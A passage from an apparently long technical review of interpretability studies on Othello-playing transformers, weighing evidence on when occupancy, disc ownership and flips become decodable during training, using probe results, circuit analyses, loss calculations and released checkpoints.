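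Average accuracy across a board could also rise smoothly even if each square improves suddenly. Suppose each square goes from its floor to near-perfect accuracy within 1,000 steps, but the 64 starting times are spread evenly over 30,000 steps. The average over squares then rises in an almost straight line for 31,000 steps. A network that learned local rules for each square separately might produce such a curve, while a colour code shared by all squares would tend to make them improve together. Averaging over several training runs also smooths out a sudden rise if it comes at a different time in each run.

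Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for bursts of this kind in a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss on each output digit every 20 steps and grouped digits with similar histories. This separated the thousands, hundreds, tens and units, which the network learned at different times, but it did not isolate carrying a 1, as only 51 per cent of the digits in the best group involved a carry. They then split each change in loss into contributions from the weights moving in different directions. When they grouped digits by these contributions, 97 per cent of the digits in one group involved a carry.

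The experiment shows that an average can hide when a network learns a particular skill. It is less clear that the hidden changes were sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a breakthrough as hidden if the sharpest bend in a group's curves comes, on average, after the overall loss has levelled off. But they locate the bend with a formula from Chen and colleagues that finds one in any curve, even a gradual one. Averages are easier to split up for boards, because researchers already know the natural groups. They can plot separate curves for each square, for early and late positions, and for each training run.

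### The time axis and the gaps between checkpoints

On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of training has the same width, which expands the early part of a run and compresses the later part. *Crosscoding Through Time* provides a good example.

The 2025 paper follows the language model Pythia-1B through training on 286 billion tokens. Its accuracy on a test of grammatical agreement rises from near chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. This interval is 1.4 per cent of training, so on a linear axis the rise looks like a vertical step at the left edge. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 128 million tokens, the same rise takes up 45 per cent of the width and looks like a slope.

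Late changes, by contrast, look more sudden on a logarithmic axis. A rise from step 400,000 to step 800,000 of a million-step run takes 40 per cent of training but fills only a tenth of the width of such an axis if it starts at step 1,000.

The 5 per cent criterion counts ordinary training steps, so the choice of plot does not affect it. However, it is easier to meet for anything a network learns early, when almost every measure is changing fast. If the board becomes decodable in the first few per cent of training, the rise will meet the criterion almost automatically. In that case, researchers should also report how many times the step count doubled during the rise, and whether other targets rose just as fast at the same time.

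In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a sudden change on a linear training axis. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, much as Chess-GPT predicts game records. Counts of correct and incorrect words showed a transition early in training that was not visible in the loss curve. But a word is correct only if all its letters are, just as a board is correct only if all its squares are, so part of the jump may come from the metric.

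Another option is to plot results against training loss instead of time, as Du and colleagues do, which puts their models of different sizes on a single curve. For Othello-GPT this could hide a sudden change, because predicting legal moves depends on the board. If the board suddenly became decodable and the loss dropped at the same time, the points would move along both axes together and could form a smooth line.

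Wide gaps between checkpoints can make a slow rise look like a step. The released *MetaOthello* checkpoints come from epochs 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250. If a probe scored low at epochs 1 and 5 and high from epoch 50 on, the plot would show a jump between two plateaus, whether the rise took a single epoch or all 45, which is 18 per cent of training.

Numerical measures of suddenness have the same weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues use an emergence score that divides the range of the results by the size of a typical step, the square root of the median squared difference between neighbouring results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent score only 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, despite the obvious jump at the end. Adding four more results at 90 per cent would reduce the median step to zero and make the score infinite without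 changing the jump.

If checkpoints are close enough together, any rise will show intermediate values, because each training step changes the weights only slightly. A rise can still count as a burst if it is short compared with the run. To measure its length, researchers can resume training from the last checkpoint before the rise and save checkpoints more often. They need the optimizer's state and the order of the training games as well as the weights, or the resumed run may differ from the original.

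## How the network works out the board, and the order this predicts

Researchers have traced how the trained Othello-GPT computes parts of the board. Some of these computations use the results of others, which suggests that during training the network learns first which squares hold a disc, then who owns each disc, then which discs the latest move flipped. The circuits support learning occupancy before ownership much better than they support learning ownership before flips.

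### Finding the occupied squares

Each token names a square, and an occupied square stays occupied, so the network can find the occupied squares just by checking which tokens have appeared. Most of this checking happens in the first layer. Its attention heads read the embeddings of earlier moves (the learned codes that enter the network) and add transformed copies of them to the current position. Nanda and colleagues calculated from the weights what the heads add for each move and compared it with the probe's direction for "empty" on that square. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite, so copying a move forward marks its square as not empty. After this attention step and before the first MLP, their probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

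The latest move needs no copying, because its embedding is already at the current position. Some first-layer neurons also respond to it. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study of one small circuit, describes a neuron called L0N260 that fires when the latest move is A4. (These names count layers from zero, so L0 is the first layer and L1 the second.)

The heads also carry information about who moved. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced one such head in a smaller Othello transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. Its attention pattern came mainly from the codes for each move's place in the game and from early features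 that mark which player made the move. The same layer can therefore supply both whether a square is occupied and who placed the disc, so the network needs little more to record who placed it than to record occupancy.

### Why the network cannot replay the game

The placement record soon goes out of date. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) reports that a move in a random game flips 2.2 discs on average. That makes about 130 flips in a full game, or two for every disc.

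A transformer cannot track a whole game by updating the board after each move, as a person would, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed at the current move and earlier ones. If the board at move 19 is complete after the sixth layer, the seventh layer is the first that can use it to compute the board at move 20. The board at move 21 would then need the eighth layer, which is the network's last. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a full game this way would take as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60.

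alfredclwong (2025), in *othello gpt 1*, considered a version in which each layer applies one more move to the board from the layer before. Eight layers could handle only eight moves this way. The network has to work out each position's board mostly from the whole move list at once, with help from unfinished boards at earlier positions.

### Working out who owns each disc

The case study shows how one neuron, L1N421, contributes to this. It fires when the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 already hold discs, and it pushes the labels of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a sensible guess because a legal move must flip at least one disc. With discs lined up next to A4, the flip probably runs along that row, and flipped discs are always "yours" afterwards.

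The circuit needs two layers:

1. The embedding of A4 and the neuron L0N260 both excite L1N421.
2. Another first-layer neuron, L0N377, inhibits L1N421 if B4 is still empty.
3. If B4 appeared earlier in the game, three attention heads carry that information forward and switch L0N377 off, which leaves L1N421 free to fire.

The rule checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied, but not who owns them, so it is sometimes wrong. The case study covered 50 games. In six, B4 or C4 was empty when a player took A4, and the neuron did not fire. It fired in the other 44 and was right about B4 and C4 in 37. In the remaining seven, at least one of the two discs was "mine", and later layers had corrected the label by the fifth layer.

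In the position examined most closely in the case study, L1N421 supplied only about 37 per cent of the change in C4's label between the first and second layers, and two similar neurons supplied much of the rest. The case study's conjecture is that the network builds the board from a great many rules like L1N421's, each tied to particular squares.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looked for such rules systematically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from up to four successive yes-or-no tests on the board, the latest move and the latest flips. The trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer.

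Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square, an enemy disc and a friendly disc along a diagonal. The team switched off the neurons for one such pattern and measured the probability of the move it allows. With the squares around the centre excluded, the probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of test positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76 per cent of those where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore help produce the predictions, but they are clearly not the only mechanism.

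The trees fit neurons best in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network turns the board into legal moves. They fit less well in the earlier layers, which compute ownership, so the evidence that the network uses local rules is stronger for legal moves than for ownership.

This may be partly because ownership also relies on a more general mechanism. He et al. found an attention layer in their smaller model that combined three partial boards. One head copied a disc's colour from the same player's previous move, and another copied colours from the opponent's move and swapped "mine" and "yours". The current position supplied the disc that had just flipped. Copying can also bring in outdated colours. He et al. suggest that newer information usually outweighs the old, and that some wrong predictions occur when it does not.

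*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes a similar "previous color circuit" in the full-size network. Attention heads carry earlier tile colours forward, and the "flipped" signal has the largest effect on the colour they write. The decision trees were not designed to find such circuits.

### Reading flips and changes between boards

Nanda and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for flipped discs at each layer. Next to their board accuracies with relative labels, its scores are:

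| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Flipped discs, F1 (%) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

One row reports accuracy and the other F1, so we can compare their shapes but not their heights. Both rows pass half of their total gain between the second and third layers, so the network does not finish the board before it starts working out the flips.

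Later layers also use the flip signal. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, the predicted moves averaged 0.49 errors relative to a board on which that disc had not flipped, down from 1.69 before the edit.

*From States to Dynamics* tested how the board representation changes from one move to the next. It paired each of 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc with another legal move from the same position that doesn't flip that disc, so the two move lists differ only in their last token. In the fully trained network, the board probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "yours" at that disc differed by 14 logits on average between the two cases, a factor of about a million in the odds.

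The paper's results on illegal moves are less clear-cut. The team replaced the latest move with an illegal one and trained linear probes to identify which rule it broke. The probes did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 of 0.64, although detecting this violation requires only occupancy. The network never saw an illegal move in training, so nothing in its training favored representing one clearly. Still, the result suggests that the simplest facts to compute may not always be the easiest to decode.

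### The argument for a fixed order

The argument that these facts should become decodable in a fixed order has four premises:

1. The rules for ownership read occupancy.
2. A flip depends on who owns the discs along a line, so detecting flips requires ownership.
3. In chess, a piece's type determines where it can capture, and rooks, bishops and queens also need clear lines. Detecting attacked squares therefore requires piece identity and occupancy.
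4. Training builds a computation only after it has built the inputs.

If all four hold, occupancy should come first in Othello, then ownership, then flips. In chess, piece identity should come before attacked squares.

The circuits support the first premise. L1N421 depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, and a single attention step can determine this almost perfectly. But the same step can also determine which player placed each disc. A probe for ownership could therefore start to improve at the same time as a probe for occupancy, then stall when further gains depend on tracking flips.

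The second premise is true of the rules of Othello but does not establish the order. The flips on move 20 depend on who owned the discs after move 19, which depends on the flips on earlier moves. Flips and ownership can't be computed with full accuracy without each other, so accuracy on both may well improve together.

A network can also detect some flips without an accurate board. L1N421 predicts them from occupancy alone. He et al. found a second-layer circuit that detects a flip when three consecutive moves lie on one line. First-layer heads supply the three squares and the players who took them, and the MLP combines these to mark the middle disc as flipped. This works because the middle disc was placed only one move earlier, so its owner before the flip is the player who placed it. Ownership is harder to work out for a disc that has already flipped several times.

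Such local patterns can reveal much of the board. Brodjian and colleagues trained a linear probe on the raw move list, with no transformer, and it made 79 per cent fewer errors than always guessing each square's most common state. Always answering "empty" is wrong on about 54 per cent of squares, and guessing the most common state can do no worse. The probe was therefore wrong on at most $0.21 \times 0.54 \approx 0.11$ of squares, so its accuracy was at least 89 per cent.

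This is well above the placement floor of 81 per cent. The full move list also shows, for example, whether an opponent later played next to a disc, which makes it more likely that the disc was flipped. A checkpoint with 89 per cent accuracy may contain little more than a convenient copy of the move list. If the floor is 89 per cent, a network has to reach about 94.5 per cent, instead of 90.5 per cent, to recover half the headroom.

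The third premise may have exceptions. Knights jump over other pieces, so their attacks do not depend on clear lines and could become decodable before those of rooks and bishops. The network may also be able to predict some attacks from typical positions before it has located every piece.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and the order of layers in a finished network cannot support it. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked how GPT models construct world models "during training", but they answered by comparing the layers of a finished Othello network. They found features for edges and corners in early layers and signs of changes to central discs in somewhat later ones.

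Gradient descent adjusts all the layers at once, so a later layer can start using an input before that input is reliable. Suppose the network correctly detects whether B4 is occupied 90 per cent of the time, and does equally well on C4, with independent errors. It then gets both right 81 per cent of the time. A rule like that of L1N421, which is itself right only 37 times out of 44, would already be useful. Better rules would strengthen the training signal for better inputs, and both could improve together.

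A weaker version of the argument still holds. A rule cannot work if its inputs carry no information, and occupancy is much easier to compute than an accurate record of flips. Occupancy should therefore become highly accurate before ownership does. It is unclear from the circuits whether ownership or flips should come first.

### What the training loss rewards

The training loss also affects the order, since gradient descent tends to learn first whatever reduces the loss fastest. If a network splits all its probability equally among $k$ squares, including the one played, its loss on that move is $\ln k$.

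In a position with 30 empty squares and 10 legal moves, a network with no information about the game spreads its probability evenly over all 60 playable squares, for a loss of $\ln 60 = 4.09$. Using occupancy to rule out the filled squares lowers the loss by 0.69, to $\ln 30 = 3.40$. Narrowing the prediction to legal moves, which also requires ownership, lowers it by another 1.10, to $\ln 10 = 2.30$.

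These values change greatly over a game. The first and last rows of the table follow from the rules, and the middle two are examples.

| Position | Empty squares | Legal moves | Gain from occupancy | Further gain from legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move | 59 | 3 | 0.02 | 2.98 |
| Middle of the game | 30 | 10 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Near the end | 5 | 3 | 2.48 | 0.51 |
| Last move | 1 | 1 | 4.09 | 0 |

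Early in the game, nearly every square is empty, so ruling out the occupied ones hardly helps. By the end, occupancy provides almost everything. Over a full game of 60 moves, the average loss with occupancy alone is

$$\frac{1}{60}\sum_{k=1}^{60} \ln k = \frac{\ln 60!}{60} \approx 3.14.$$

Brodjian and colleagues calculated that the best possible loss is 2.01, and their trained network reached 2.03. Knowing which squares are occupied lowers the loss by about 0.95 per move on average, and knowing which moves are legal lowers it by another 1.13.

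This split overstates the value of ownership, because occupancy also shows which empty squares touch a disc, and a legal move must be on one of those squares. After the first move, only 14 of the 59 empty squares touch a disc. Restricting the prediction to those 14 reduces the loss from 4.08 to 2.64, which is nearly half of the gain attributed to legality in the table. In the middle-game example, occupancy and ownership would reduce the loss equally if 24 or 25 of the 30 empty squares touched a disc.

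Learning ownership still lowers the loss a lot, but ownership is harder to compute than occupancy. Copying earlier moves forward takes one attention step, whereas ownership takes many rules spread over several layers. The loss therefore probably falls quickly at first as the network learns occupancy, and more slowly as it learns ownership. If the network learned occupancy completely before anything else, its loss would level off near 3.1, or lower if it also learned that moves have to touch a disc. If the loss passes through this range without levelling off, occupancy and ownership probably improved together.

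The benefit of tracking ownership also varies by position, and late in the game it reduces the loss only a little. This fits what Nanda and colleagues found in the trained network. From about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. Board accuracy also drops towards the end of the game, though they could not tell whether an accurate board is less useful at this stage or harder to compute. Either way, ownership may become decodable later in training for late-game positions than for early ones.

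Brodjian and colleagues changed the rules of the game to see what training adds. In one variant, discs never flip, and a player may move to any empty square next to a disc of their own. The colours still determine which moves are legal, but a linear probe reads the board equally well from the trained network and the raw move list, removing 98.8 per cent of the errors of the constant guess in both cases. In standard Othello, training raises this share from 79.2 to 97.5 per cent, so most of what it adds to the decodable board is the effect of flips.

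### Many small steps or one large one

If the network learned each local rule independently, average board accuracy should rise in many small steps. The rule of L1N421 applies directly at only one of the 60 moves in a game, when a player takes A4, and it affects three of the 64 squares. Learning it perfectly could change at most $3/(60 \times 64)$, or 0.08 per cent, of the square labels in a game. If attention heads carried the result to 30 later moves, it could change up to about 2 per cent. Even that would be hard to see in an average over thousands of positions.

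A colour code shared by all the squares could produce a larger jump. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for one in the finished network. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, theirs learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, which all the squares share. It computes a matrix $B$ from the residual stream and scores each combination as

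$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per state, and reached 99 per cent accuracy with little more than half the parameters of the ordinary probe. One axis of the state vectors separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". The square vectors partly reproduce the board's layout, since about 60 per cent of their nearest neighbours are also neighbours on the board.

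If the network developed such a code during training, a better "mine" or "yours" axis could improve the decoding of every square at once. But the finding is only weak evidence for a burst. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores the board in this form. Their probe still reads $52 \times 2 = 104$ numbers from the residual stream, while separate probes would need 128, two for each of the 64 squares, so the squares share only a little. Even if all the squares share a code for storing colours, the network may still have to learn separate rules for working out the colour of each one.

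The attention heads that separate the two players' moves are a more plausible cause of a burst, because ownership of every square depends on who made each move. If the network learned this distinction quickly, ownership could become easier to decode across the whole board within a short period. The network might then slowly accumulate rules for flips, so a single training run could include both a burst and a gradual rise.

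Curves for individual squares would help distinguish these possibilities. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either long diagonal, so A4, D1, E8 and H5 play equivalent roles in random games. If the network learns local rules in order of usefulness, these four squares should become decodable at similar times, while squares with different roles, such as A4 and C3, could become decodable at very different times. A shared mechanism should instead make squares all over the board improve at the same checkpoints.

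## Othello: evidence from probes

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that follows board probes through the training of an Othello network, and so none with separate curves for occupancy, ownership and flips. One project has released checkpoints that researchers could use to produce such curves, and several studies of trained networks provide indirect evidence.

Probe accuracy at the end of training, at least, is well known. With relative labels, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, reached 99.5 per cent on a network they trained themselves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports 99.4 per cent, and *From States to Dynamics* reports between 99.4 and 99.5 per cent for each of the three deepest layers.

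The result depends on the probe even for a fully trained network. With black and white labels, Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe classified 98.3 per cent of squares correctly. Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* used the same released network and labels but fitted each probe on only a few thousand positions. Its nonlinear probe reached 89 per cent, which is 45 per cent of the headroom above the placement floor. If acquisition requires half the headroom, Garg's result would mean that the fully trained network has not acquired the board. The probe could also make an early checkpoint look too weak.

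### The MetaOthello checkpoints

*MetaOthello* introduced variants of Othello to study how one network handles several sets of rules. It trained four networks on a single game each and four on mixtures of two games, all with the 8 layers and 512-number vectors of the original Othello-GPT. Each single-game network made 250 passes, or epochs, through 20 million random games. The paper scored predictions on a scale where 0 means guessing evenly among all moves and 1 means matching the true probabilities of the legal ones. By the end of training, the network for standard Othello scored 0.995.

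The team released checkpoints from epochs 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250 for seven of the eight networks, including all the single-game ones. They also released linear board probes, but the *MetaOthello* model card lists only one set per training run. Each single-game network has eight probes, one per layer, and their filenames give the game and layer but no epoch. These probes were presumably trained on the finished networks, so probing the early checkpoints would require training new ones.

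Other researchers could train probes using the *MetaOthello* dataset. Its card describes 20 million games of each variant, with the board after every move stored as −1 for black, 1 for white and 0 for empty. All the Othello targets can be computed from these boards. A square is occupied if its entry is not 0, and its disc has just flipped if the entry changed sign on the latest move. To find whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", researchers compare its entry with the colour of the player to move, taking passes into account.

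The spacing of the checkpoints is a bigger obstacle. Twenty million games in batches of 4,096 make about 4,900 training steps per epoch.

| Checkpoint | Training steps so far | Share of the run since the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 4,900 | 0.4% |
| Epoch 5 | 24,400 | 1.6% |
| Epoch 50 | 244,000 | 18% |
| Epoch 150 | 732,000 | 40% |
| Epoch 250 | 1,221,000 | 40% |

Most of the rise in board accuracy may be over before the first checkpoint in this table. A schedule that started at step 250 and doubled each time would have saved five earlier checkpoints. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a smaller Othello network for only 5,000 steps, with batches a quarter of the size. Their linear probes did better than chance even at recovering discs with no bearing on the next move. But their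 learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights, was 20 times the highest rate in *MetaOthello*, so the first released checkpoint could also fall in the middle of the rise.

If a target is above its threshold at epoch 1, the release can show only that the network acquired it within the first 0.4 per cent of training. If two targets are, their order is unknown. Their rises would also count as bursts under the 5 per cent rule, but the rule is very lenient here because 5 per cent of the run is 61,000 steps, or 12.5 epochs. According to the team, training converged well before epoch 250 and continued only so that every network had the same amount of training. If they had stopped at epoch 50, the limit would have been 2.5 epochs, and a rise whose middle half took five epochs would have counted as gradual instead of as a burst.

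Probing for a feature that becomes decodable later would be more informative. If a probe for occupancy were above its threshold at epoch 1, and a probe for the owner of repeatedly flipped discs were still below its threshold at epoch 5, that would show that occupancy became decodable first in this run, without any further training of the network.

To study changes within the first epoch, researchers would have to repeat it from random weights and save checkpoints more often, which takes little compute compared with the full run. Getting checkpoints between epochs 5 and 50 is harder, because they would want to resume training from epoch 5. The released files are about 101 megabytes each, the size of 25 million four-byte weights, so they probably leave out the optimizer's state, which an exact continuation needs.

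The team trained each network only once, using a single random seed, so the order in which a network acquires the targets could be due to chance. One variant, Iago, partly makes up for this. It uses the rules of standard Othello but has a fixed, scrambled assignment of tokens to squares. Since a transformer's token embeddings start out random, the scramble should make the game no easier or harder to learn. The Iago network is therefore close to a second run on standard Othello, and researchers could check whether both networks acquire the targets in the same order.

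### Separating occupancy from ownership

Another variant, NoMidFlip, keeps Othello's starting position and its rule for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in each outflanked line. The same sequence of moves produces the same board in both games until a move outflanks at least three discs in one line. After that, discs can differ in colour between the two boards, but the occupied squares stay the same.

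*MetaOthello* trained one network on a mixture of both games, fitted separate board probes for each, and compared the probes' directions. The directions for "empty" were nearly identical. Those for "mine" and "yours" differed, most of all on squares where the two games' rules most often disagree about the colour. How likely the rules were to disagree about a square explained 95 per cent of the variation between squares in how much their directions differed after the last layer, and 35 per cent after layer 5.

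Training can therefore change how the network represents a disc's owner, square by square, while barely changing how it represents occupancy. The two could plausibly also develop at different times, but this comparison does not show that they did, because it comes from a finished network. The differences are also small. The average cosine similarity between the two games' directions was about 0.95 in early and late layers, and the standard Othello directions worked nearly as well as NoMidFlip's own for editing a NoMidFlip board.

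A third variant, DelFlank, could test why occupancy should come first. In DelFlank, outflanked discs leave the board instead of flipping, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. A disc placed on C4 may later disappear, so knowing which tokens have appeared is no longer enough to tell which squares are occupied. If occupancy comes first in Othello because it is easy to compute, it should lose much of its lead in DelFlank. The release includes checkpoints of a DelFlank network at the same five epochs.

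DelFlank also provides an example of a board that was still hard to decode after 250 epochs. Random DelFlank games rarely stay legal in standard Othello for long. Out of 20 million, the team expected about 19,500 to be legal in both games after five moves, and about 19 after ten. They gave a network trained on both games longer sequences that were legal in both, and probed it after layer 5. The probe for the standard board was about 99 per cent accurate. The DelFlank probe did well on ordinary DelFlank games but reached only 67 per cent on these sequences.

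Pushing the activations after layer 2 in a direction associated with DelFlank raised the layer-5 probe's accuracy from 67 to 77 per cent, so the network could represent more of the DelFlank board than it normally did on these sequences. During training, keeping that board in such cases had almost never improved the network's predictions. How decodable a fact becomes therefore depends on how often it helps with predictions, as well as on how long training lasts.

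### Why the network represents discs it does not need yet

Even in ordinary games, the colour of many discs has no effect on which moves are legal next. A disc's colour can affect this only if the disc shares a row, column or diagonal with an empty square. After Black opens with F5, changing the colour of any of the five discs would change White's legal moves. Late in the game, many discs no longer share a line with an empty square, so their colour has no effect. Probes still recover many of these discs, which is odd if the network learns only what helps it predict the next move.

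Rofin and colleagues explain this by dividing the training signal into three parts. Take the residual stream vector after move 20, at some layer. The gradient of the loss is the sum

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}.$$

- The direct part comes from the prediction of move 21 and passes through this vector. It rewards information that helps with the very next move.
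- The pre-cached part comes from the predictions of later moves, whose attention heads can read this vector. It rewards information that will be useful later.
- The shared part bypasses the vector altogether. It still changes what the vector contains, because the same weights process every position. If the network learns to work out the owner of C4 at move 12, where it matters, the same weights may work it out at move 20, where it does not.

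To measure how much each part contributes to a board feature, the team first trained an Othello network and fitted linear probes to it. They then repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same order of games. At each step, they compared the current network's reading along a probe direction $w$ with the finished network's reading on the same input:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\langle w, r_{\theta}\rangle - \langle w, r_{\theta^*}\rangle\right)^2.$$

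$r_\theta$ is the vector produced by the current weights and $r_{\theta^*}$ the one produced by the final weights. A part of the gradient has positive influence if following it brings the two readings closer together. The team added up these influences over the run, separately for discs that matter for the next move and discs that do not. The table gives the midpoint of each total's 95 per cent confidence interval, with the interval in brackets, in arbitrary units.

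| Part of the signal | Discs that matter for the next move | Discs that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7.6 (2.9 to 12.4) | −1.0 (−4.7 to 2.7) |
| Pre-cached | −0.7 (−2.0 to 0.7) | 1.8 (0.6 to 3.1) |
| Shared | 8.6 (4.8 to 12.5) | 6.4 (2.9 to 9.9) |
| Total | 15.6 (12.1 to 19.1) | 7.2 (4.4 to 10.1) |

The direct signal helps the network represent discs that matter but has no clear effect on how it represents the others. Those representations develop mainly through shared weights, which supply almost 90 per cent of the total influence on them, while pre-caching adds a little. This fits the probe results, in which discs that matter were easier to decode than the others at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

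The gap alone would be weaker evidence, because discs that do not matter are more common late in the game, when many have flipped repeatedly, so their owners may simply be harder to compute. The influence estimates support the team's explanation more directly, but they cover only 16 central squares at every fourth move. They also come from a single training run, so the intervals do not include variation between runs. The results for individual positions were noisy. The direct signal seemed to become less important relative to pre-caching as games went on, but the team wanted more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

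The results suggest that the owners of discs that affect the legal moves may become decodable earlier in training, because the total influence on these discs is about twice as large as on other discs. Researchers could test this by plotting separate checkpoint curves for both kinds of disc. A single curve for ownership would mix the two groups, and this alone could make it rise quickly at first and then slowly.

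The same reasoning gives some support to the idea that occupancy develops before ownership. An occupied square is never a legal move, so occupancy helps with the next prediction throughout the game, while the owner of a particular disc often does not. Rofin and colleagues did not test this. They left empty squares out of the influence estimates, and their probes predict a single number for each square (1 for "mine", −1 for "yours" and 0 for "empty"). They score each probe by the correlation between its predictions and the true values. If a network represented occupancy perfectly but nothing about owners, the probe could do little better than predict a value near 0 everywhere, and the correlation would be close to zero. The same network could score about 73 per cent on ordinary three-way accuracy. A curve of these correlations over training would therefore show little of how occupancy develops.

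### Training each position only for its own prediction

Rofin and colleagues also trained an Othello network "myopically". In ordinary training, an error in predicting move 30 can change how the network processes move 10, because attention carries information from the earlier position to the later one. Myopic training blocks the gradient along these connections. Attention still carries information forward, but only the error in a position's own next-move prediction changes how the network processes that position.

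The myopic network trained much less stably than the ordinary one and never performed as well. The board state was also much harder to decode from its activations. Both networks had 6 layers and vectors of 256 numbers, and trained for 5,000 steps. The ordinary network's probe scores were lower than in earlier work, partly because the network was smaller and the scoring was different.

A simpler task in the same study shows why blocking these gradients can do so much damage. The network reads ten random tokens and must then output the token that most often came right after "A". A two-layer network can solve this if its first layer marks every token that follows an "A" and its second layer counts the marked tokens. When the network makes these marks, they don't help it predict the next token, because that token is random. Ordinary networks answered correctly 99 per cent of the time, and myopic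 ones only 76 per cent.

Othello circuits that copy a disc's colour from an earlier move have the same structure. They work only if the vector at the earlier move already contains the colour, whether or not that disc mattered at the time. Myopic training does not reward storing the colour for later use, though the network may still learn to store it at positions where it matters immediately.

This large effect is consistent with the small pre-cached influences in the table, because those count only the signal that passes through one chosen vector. An error at move 30 can also reach the weights through the vector at move 20. When the team measures the vector at move 10, the part of that signal that bypasses it counts as shared. Myopic training blocks the signal through every earlier vector, so it also removes some of what the table counts as shared influence.

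This dependence between positions could also affect the speed of learning. Storing a colour for later brings little benefit until some attention head reads it, and the head has nothing useful to read until an earlier position stores the colour. If training had to develop both the storing and the reading, ownership might improve slowly until the two began to work together, and then much faster. But the direct and shared signals already train the network to represent many colours, so a head could have useful information to read from early on. The instability of the myopic run does not settle this, because that network lacked the normal signal.

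The team's method could provide more evidence. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the team plotted the influences over training for a feature that tracks a token's position in a story. Pre-caching began to affect the feature only partway through the run. For Othello, the team published the sums, although the method computes the mismatch $R$ at every training batch. A plot of $R$ over time would show when the network's reading of each square approached its final value. It would not be a full probe curve, because it reuses the finished network's directions.

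### Why depth cannot replace training time

In an older comparison, Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks with 1 to 8 layers, and either 1 or 8 attention heads per layer, on more than 20 million random games. They regularly checked during training how often the predicted moves were legal, but trained probes only on the finished networks.

In the 8-layer network, probe accuracy with relative labels rose from 90.8 per cent after the first layer to 99.5 per cent after the sixth, almost the same as Nanda and colleagues found. Accuracy after the first layer was about the same whether the network had 1, 4 or 8 layers. Even the one-layer networks contained attention heads that attended only to one player's moves.

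Whether a one-layer network has learned the board state depends on the floor against which its probe accuracy is measured. Its accuracy of about 91 per cent is just over halfway from the placement floor of 81 per cent to a perfect score. But the results of Brodjian and colleagues imply that a linear probe on the raw move list is at least 89 per cent accurate. Measured from 89 per cent, the network has covered only about a sixth of the distance to a perfect score. In the 8-layer network, the second layer, at 94.8 per cent, is the first to pass the halfway point between 89 and 100 per cent.

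Hazineh and colleagues also edited each network's representation of the board. For two possible moves from the same position, they changed the activations after one move to match the board after the other, then checked whether the predictions changed accordingly. The edits failed in one-layer networks but worked in a network with 4 layers and one head per layer. In the 8-layer network, they worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no effect, even though the probes were near their peak accuracy there.

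The team concluded that shallow networks represent the board without using it. But the test could miss such use in a one-layer network, because it edits the layer's output, which is too late to affect any computation inside the layer. Only the final output step remains after the edit. The last layers of the deep network have a similar problem. When tracking decodability over training, the result is a reason to repeat the edits at several checkpoints and in the middle layers, since the board could become decodable before the network begins to use it.

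The rise from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent does not show how decodability changes during training, because a fully trained one-layer network is not equivalent to an early checkpoint of a deeper one. The one-layer network has found a good solution for a single layer, whereas an 8-layer network at step 500 has eight partly trained layers. In the 8-layer network, the second layer may still be useless because the first does not yet supply reliable inputs, or several layers may each have learned part of the same computation. Its probe scores could rise with depth, stay flat or even fall.

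### Why more games are not the same as more steps

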